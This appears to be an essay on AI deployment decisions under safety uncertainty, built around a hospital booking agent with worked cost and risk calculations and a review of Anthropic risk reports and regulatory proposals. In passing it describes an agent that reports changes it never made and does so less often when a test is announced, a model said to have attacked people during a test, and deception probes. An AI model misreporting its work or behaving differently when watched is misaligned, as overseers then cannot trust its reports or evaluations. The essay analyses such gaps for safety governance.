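Reports also go out of date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report described the situation on 15 July, a month before publication. Mythos 5 attacked real people in a UK AISI test later that July, and Anthropic mentioned the incident before it could read the transcripts. A fixed schedule is useful, but after an event like that, developers should issue a new statement without waiting for the next scheduled report.

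### A gap statement for the booking agent

A gap statement for the booking agent can be much shorter than 186 pages, because the system does one job for one hospital. It should give sizes where the developer has them and admit where there is no evidence at all. For dangers that nobody thought of, it can at least record who looked. Like METR's redaction statement, it should also explain whether any conclusion depends on what the developer is withholding. The developer could write:

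> We tested version 4 of the agent with the instructions and calendar tool in use on 1 March. We have a machine-checked proof that the permission filter refuses changes outside the user's clinic. We found no leaks in 3,000 simulated conversations, but our oracle caught only 46 of 50 planted leaks, so at 95 percent confidence we can rule out only leak rates above about 1 in 920, or 11 leaks a day. Your limit is one a year. The agent reported changes it had not made in 12 of 1,000 conversations, which would be about 120 a day. When we announced a test, the figure fell to 3 in 1,000. We have not measured how often the agent delays a treatment by mishandling an appointment at the right clinic. We assume that the login service identifies each patient and clinic correctly, that the filter's code behaves like the mathematical model in the proof, and that every change passes through the filter, except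 those from your overnight import job, which we know does not use it. We did not consider attacks by hospital staff or conversations in languages other than English. Our simulated patients included no twins and nobody who attends two clinics, no conversation was longer than 20 messages, and the calendar never contained an error. We ask you to count the patients this affects. Three of our engineers spent two days listing hazards, without a nurse or receptionist. We are keeping the transcripts and the deception probe's settings confidential, but your safety officer may examine both at our office. The leak figure depends on the transcripts, and nothing in this statement depends on the probe. To detect failures, we recommend comparing the changes the agent reported with the calendar each night, looking for calendar changes that have no matching request through the filter, and asking clinic staff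 every week about lost slots and postponed scans. We also recommend treating any patient's report of seeing someone else's details as a leak until you have checked it. This statement expires on 1 September, or sooner if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the records it can read, or if you confirm one leak or one seriously delayed treatment. We will tell you before we change anything.

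## How an uncovered region should weigh in a decision to deploy

A gap statement lists for the hospital what the developer has not shown, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the agent on. People treat the uncovered part of a safety claim in four ways: they count it as unsafe until somebody shows otherwise, weigh it by the harm it might conceal, compare its risk with the risk of doing without the system, or keep the system from operating there. These rules can lead to different decisions even when everyone accepts the same evidence.

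### The hospital's choice

A large gap in the booking agent's file concerns urgent appointments, such as scans for suspected cancer, because nobody has measured how often the agent mishandles them. Suppose the hospital works with these figures:

- One conversation in ten, or 365,000 a year, concerns an urgent appointment, and all serious delays arise from these.
- The telephone clerks who do the job now seriously delay 30 treatments a year.
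- The safety officer sees a 90 percent chance that the agent is sound and would delay one treatment a year, and a 10 percent chance that it has a fault and would delay 150.
- Moving the clerks to other work would save £800,000 a year, and the hospital values avoiding a serious delay at £20,000.
- A month-long test would cost £20,000. It would replay 25,000 past urgent requests on a copy of the calendar, and would show about ten delays if the agent had the fault and probably none if it didn't.
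- Without the test, nobody would notice the fault during the first year.

The 10 percent is the officer's judgement and isn't based on any test. The clerks far exceed the hospital's limit of one serious delay a year, but the hospital set that limit only for the agent.

### Counting the gap as unsafe

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk AI system should have to show regulators that its risks are below set limits. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The paper gives no time period for these figures, so a regulator would have to add one. Its precedents include nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000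 years.

Under this rule, ignorance counts against the developer. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen erosion in the rocket's joints on earlier flights that ended safely. Feynman took the erosion as a warning that they did not understand the equipment, and he did not think the earlier safe flights guaranteed that later ones would be safe.

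The rule also gives developers a reason to examine the gaps in verification. The booking agent's developer knows the agent best and earns money if the hospital deploys it. If an unexamined gap counted as safe, the developer would benefit from leaving it unexamined.

But even a good system may be unable to meet the burden of proof. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent delays at most one treatment a year, the developer would need about 1.1 million urgent conversations without a delay. An agent that caused exactly one delay a year would have only a 5 percent chance of passing that test. The hospital would probably reject it and keep the clerks, who never had to pass such a test and delay 30 treatments a year.

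Evidence from inside the model might reduce the burden. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer perhaps 100 models that behave identically, including an unknown number that are deceptive, and asking it to identify the deceptive ones from their internal activity alone. A developer who failed this test could hardly rely on a probe that detects no deception. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about a model's internal mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen the case for its safety.

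### Weighing the gap by expected harm

Instead of asking for proof, the hospital could multiply each possible outcome by its probability. Compared with keeping the clerks, a year with the agent is worth the money saved plus £20,000 for each delay avoided:

sound agent: £800,000 + 29 × £20,000 = £1.38 million

faulty agent: £800,000 − 120 × £20,000 = −£1.60 million

deploying now: 0.9 × £1.38 million − 0.1 × £1.60 million = £1.08 million

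The hospital could also find out more before it decides. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker would do, on average, by learning something first. If the hospital could learn at once and for free whether the agent had the fault, it would avoid a 10 percent chance of losing £1.6 million, so the answer would be worth £160,000. The real test costs £20,000 and postpones the benefits by a month:

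testing first: 0.9 × £1.38 million × 11/12 − £20,000 = £1.12 million

Testing first is therefore worth about £37,000 more than deploying now. The developer could repeat this calculation for each gap to decide which to test first and when to stop, making the principle of proportionate effort more precise.

This answer is weak because it depends on the officer's guess about the chance of a fault. If that chance were below about 8 percent, the hospital would do better to deploy without the test, and nobody has the data to tell an 8 percent chance from a 10 percent one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were still too new for good quantitative analysis. Forecasting methods have since improved, but they need tests of the behaviour in question, and the hospital has none for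 urgent appointments.

### Comparing the system with the alternative

The hospital will harm some patients whichever option it chooses. If it deploys the agent now, it should expect 15.9 serious delays in the first year (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 150), compared with 30 if it keeps the clerks. Someone who asks only whether the agent is safer than the clerks would deploy it now.

This comparison shows that demanding proof before deployment can mean more delays on average, which people easily overlook. However, the agent's average of 15.9 includes a one in ten chance of 150 delays, five times the clerks' total. The result also depends on the alternative the hospital chooses. If it could halve the clerks' delays with a better checklist, the agent would no longer have the lower average.

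AI developers often compare their systems with rivals' instead. A company can argue that withholding its model would achieve little if customers could get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But every company can argue this at once. If four companies each release a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.9 percent. A fifth company could truthfully say that its model is no riskier than the others, but releasing it would raise that chance to 4.9 percent.

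A developer should therefore report the risk of its own system as well as the comparison. As thezvi notes with approval, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist.

### Restricting use to what the evidence covers

ISO 21448 is a car industry standard for systems that can cause harm while working exactly as designed. For example, an automatic braking system may fail to recognise a pedestrian against low sun even though no part has broken. Engineers using the standard classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. They redesign or restrict the system to deal with known unsafe scenarios, and search for unknown ones by testing and by monitoring cars on the road.

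The hospital could apply the same idea by letting the agent handle routine appointments and sending urgent ones to the clerks. If this saved £700,000 instead of £800,000, the hospital would keep most of the savings without estimating how the agent handles urgent cases. It would also monitor the boundary by counting the urgent appointments that reached the agent by mistake.

This works only if something can recognise the boundary reliably. If the calendar labelled only 98 percent of urgent appointments correctly, about 7,300 urgent conversations a year would still reach the agent. If the agent had the fault, it would delay about three treatments a year, which is over the limit. A hospital also can't draw a boundary around a danger that nobody has thought of. For such dangers, it could only limit how many patients use the agent at first and watch for surprises.

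The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes similar measures, such as admitting only vetted users at first and expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in.

### Where the rules disagree

The hospital can also combine restriction with testing by using the agent only for routine appointments during the test month. The test would then delay much less of the benefit. If the test revealed a fault, the hospital could keep the agent on routine work.

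| What the hospital does | Expected serious delays in the first year | Expected benefit compared with the clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the clerks | 30 | £0 |
| Deploys the agent for everything now | 15.9 | £1.08 million |
| Tests for a month, then deploys if it finds no fault | 6.1 | £1.12 million |
| Deploys for routine appointments only | 30 | £0.70 million |
| Deploys for routine appointments and tests for a month, then extends use if it finds no fault | 6.1 | £1.24 million |

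Someone who counts gaps as unsafe would keep the clerks, at least for urgent appointments. Comparing the agent only with the clerks would justify deploying it for everything now. Restricting the agent without testing it limits the risk from the agent but does nothing for the 30 patients whose treatment the clerks delay. Weighing expected harm favours the combined plan in the last row, which has the highest benefit and ties for the fewest delays.

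This does not prove that the combined plan is right, because the calculation allows for only two kinds of agent, one that causes a single delay a year and one that causes 150. By the earlier formula for clean tests, 25,000 replays without a delay would still leave open a rate of up to 44 delays a year, more than the clerks cause. The test may therefore be much less conclusive for a sceptic who thinks other rates are possible. The hospital should keep auditing urgent appointments after it extends the agent's use.

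### When nobody can undo the decision

We have assumed so far that the hospital would not notice the fault for a year. If a monthly audit would reveal it, and the hospital would then bring the clerks back, deploying for everything now would be worth £1.23 million, almost as much as the combined plan. The expected number of delays would fall to 4.9. Being able to reverse its decision would be worth about £147,000 to the hospital. If the clerks had found other jobs, the hospital would lose that value, even though the audit would still reveal the fault.

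Patients cannot recover lost time. If the agent had the fault, about 12 people would suffer a serious delay before the first audit, and some might have a cancer that had become untreatable. That is a good reason to prevent harm rather than detect it afterwards. But delays caused by the clerks are just as permanent, so it is not automatically a reason to keep them.

The case for waiting is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep using the model even if the developer later finds a danger. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that such models are difficult to control after release. It lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British arrangements for AI safety. After such a release, a test result can only help other people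 defend themselves, because the developer can no longer withhold the model.

### When someone looks for the gap

An expected-harm calculation normally assumes that dangerous cases come up as often as they do in ordinary use. Suppose a certain sequence of messages makes the agent leak a patient's record, and patients would send it by chance once in ten million conversations. The hospital should expect about one leak every three years, well within its limit. But a thief who discovered the sequence could repeat it a thousand times in one night. The hospital would then need to know how hard the flaw is to find and how much a thief would gain from it, and test statistics don't measure either.

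An attacker also changes the comparison with the clerks. A caller can trick a clerk into revealing a record, but the clerk takes calls one at a time and may grow suspicious. A trick that works on one copy of the agent will probably work on all of them.

Restriction still helps if the attacker can't influence the boundary. If the agent itself decided which appointments were urgent, an attacker could try to persuade it to treat an urgent scan as routine. A separate program that read the calendar's label would be much harder to manipulate. Limiting database access to the logged-in patient's record would be even better, since an attacker would need a patient's password.

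The developer also has to be careful about who sees the gap statement. The hospital's safety officer needs to know that nobody tested conversations longer than 20 messages, but that would also be useful to a thief. The developer could give the hospital the details in confidence and tell the public which kinds of gap remain.

### When several gaps share a cause

Suppose the booking agent has five gaps, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a failure this year. If the failures are independent, the hospital has about a 5 percent chance of at least one and almost no chance of all five. If all five gaps depend on the same login service, there might be a 1 percent chance that all five cause failures together and a 99 percent chance that none does.

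The expected number of failures is 0.05 in both cases, so an assessor who only counts failures would miss the difference in cost. The hospital's staff might cope with one failure at a cost of £100,000, but five at once might close its clinics and cost £5 million. The expected cost would then be about £5,000 if the gaps were independent and £50,000 if they shared a cause.

A shared cause also makes investigation more valuable, because one check of the login service could deal with five gaps. But a shared cause can also make the boundary and the monitoring fail together. If the same wrong label sends an urgent scan to the agent and hides it from the audit, the hospital will not learn of the mistake from its monitoring.

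The same problem arises between hospitals. Clerks in different towns mostly make different mistakes on different days. If 50 hospitals used the same agent, one bad update could delay scans in all of them at once, and they could not take each other's patients. A hospital that compared the agent only with its own clerks would miss this risk, which is one reason for a national regulator to take an interest.

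### Safety margins

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by keeping a distance between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit. Under the EU Code, developers of the most advanced models must apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty that the margin should reflect:

- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
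- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have proved inaccurate.
- Safeguards may work less well than expected because someone gets round them or turns them off.

Developers who follow the Code may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must explain to the EU's AI Office their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would stop holding. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act.

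Samwald and colleagues call for an "appropriate" margin but do not say how large it should be. The booking agent's developer could base the margin on its own past estimates of failure rates. If actual rates had been up to three times those estimates, it should require an estimate of at most one delay every three years to meet a limit of one a year.

The developer can't set a margin of this kind for urgent appointments because it has no estimate to start from. The Code also allows developers to express risk in words such as "moderate". That may be the only honest option for some risks, but readers then can't tell whether a margin is a factor of two or a hundred.

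### How Anthropic treated its uncertainty

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi, who strongly agreed with the change, explains that the claims in the company's argument would still have added up to "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because its general uncertainty had increased. The higher rating amounts to a verbal safety margin for that uncertainty.

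Anthropic was right to let the incidents affect the rating even though they did not refute any particular step of its argument. But readers can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low", or whether the change altered any decision. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

thezvi also doubts that formal thresholds decide much. He expects a leading company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find some reason to ignore it. He also expects the company to act if a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the line. He would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even when they think a case should not count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model.

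Anthropic made a more costly decision in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

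This is close to counting a gap as unsafe, because Anthropic held back without evidence that the next model would be dangerous. But it applied the rule to a model it had not yet trained, and Rojas notes that the delay did not affect the models already available. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei gives a minimum length for the delay but no test that the company must pass before training starts. Without one, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic closed the gap or just waited until January.

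Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to a report summary published by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses while its competitors continue falls behind without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposes a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. This objection to pausing alone is weaker when a company pauses to protect its own model weights, since better security reduces the risk of theft whatever rivals do.

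### Whether findings change decisions

A test is useful for a decision only if a bad result might change that decision. In the hospital's case, testing first was worth £37,000 more than deploying now because the hospital would keep the clerks if it found the fault. That advantage would shrink if managers were so committed to the launch that they might go ahead despite a bad result, and it would disappear if the chance that they would act on one were below 75 percent.

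The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often AI companies act on the results of outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other outside evaluators, and found 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

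Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the study does not show that they ignored 86 percent of the findings. But outsiders cannot count on an undocumented repair. Governments also did little in response. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and the action was binding in only one case.

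The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, like those for food, drugs, energy and transport. The hospital could do this on a small scale by writing down, before the test, what result would stop the launch and who has the authority to stop it. Managers would then find it harder to explain away ten delayed scans.

### Who decides, and who bears the risk

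The House of Commons committee wants government to make more of these decisions. The gaps it identifies include the lack of defined risk thresholds, of safety evidence before release, and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. It points out that the UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company's safety assessment differs from the public one. Its proposals include a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. If a regulator set thresholds and required evidence before release, Britain would have a system close to the one Wasil and colleagues describe.

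The British government had taken a different position in April. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, said that Britain should regulate nearly all AI systems at the point where people use them. That works well for gaps that depend on local facts, such as how clerks label urgent scans, because only the hospital can check them. It works less well for a fault in a model that thousands of organisations use, because each would have to find the fault separately.

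Some of these disagreements are about facts. The hospital could test the agent to learn how likely it is to have the fault, and check its own records to learn how many treatments the clerks delay. Whether rivals would continue during a pause is also a factual question, although people may have to answer it before they have good evidence.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted every number in the table. The finance director may want to deploy now because the average number of delays would fall and the hospital would save money. A patients' group may refuse to accept a one in ten chance of a much worse year, especially if most of the delays would affect people who struggle to explain themselves in writing. Another test would not settle this, because they disagree about who should bear the risk and how much risk a better average can justify.

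A contract can shift some of the financial risk to the developer and indicate how likely the developer thinks the fault is. The hospital could ask the developer to pay £20,000 for each serious delay the agent causes, which would total £3 million over the year if the fault is present. The developer should expect to pay £30,000 if it thinks the chance of the fault is 1 percent, or £300,000 if it privately shares the safety officer's 10 percent doubt. If it calls the risk tiny but refuses to accept it at any reasonable price, the hospital has a reason to doubt that description, although a small company may refuse simply because it could not survive a £3 million bill.
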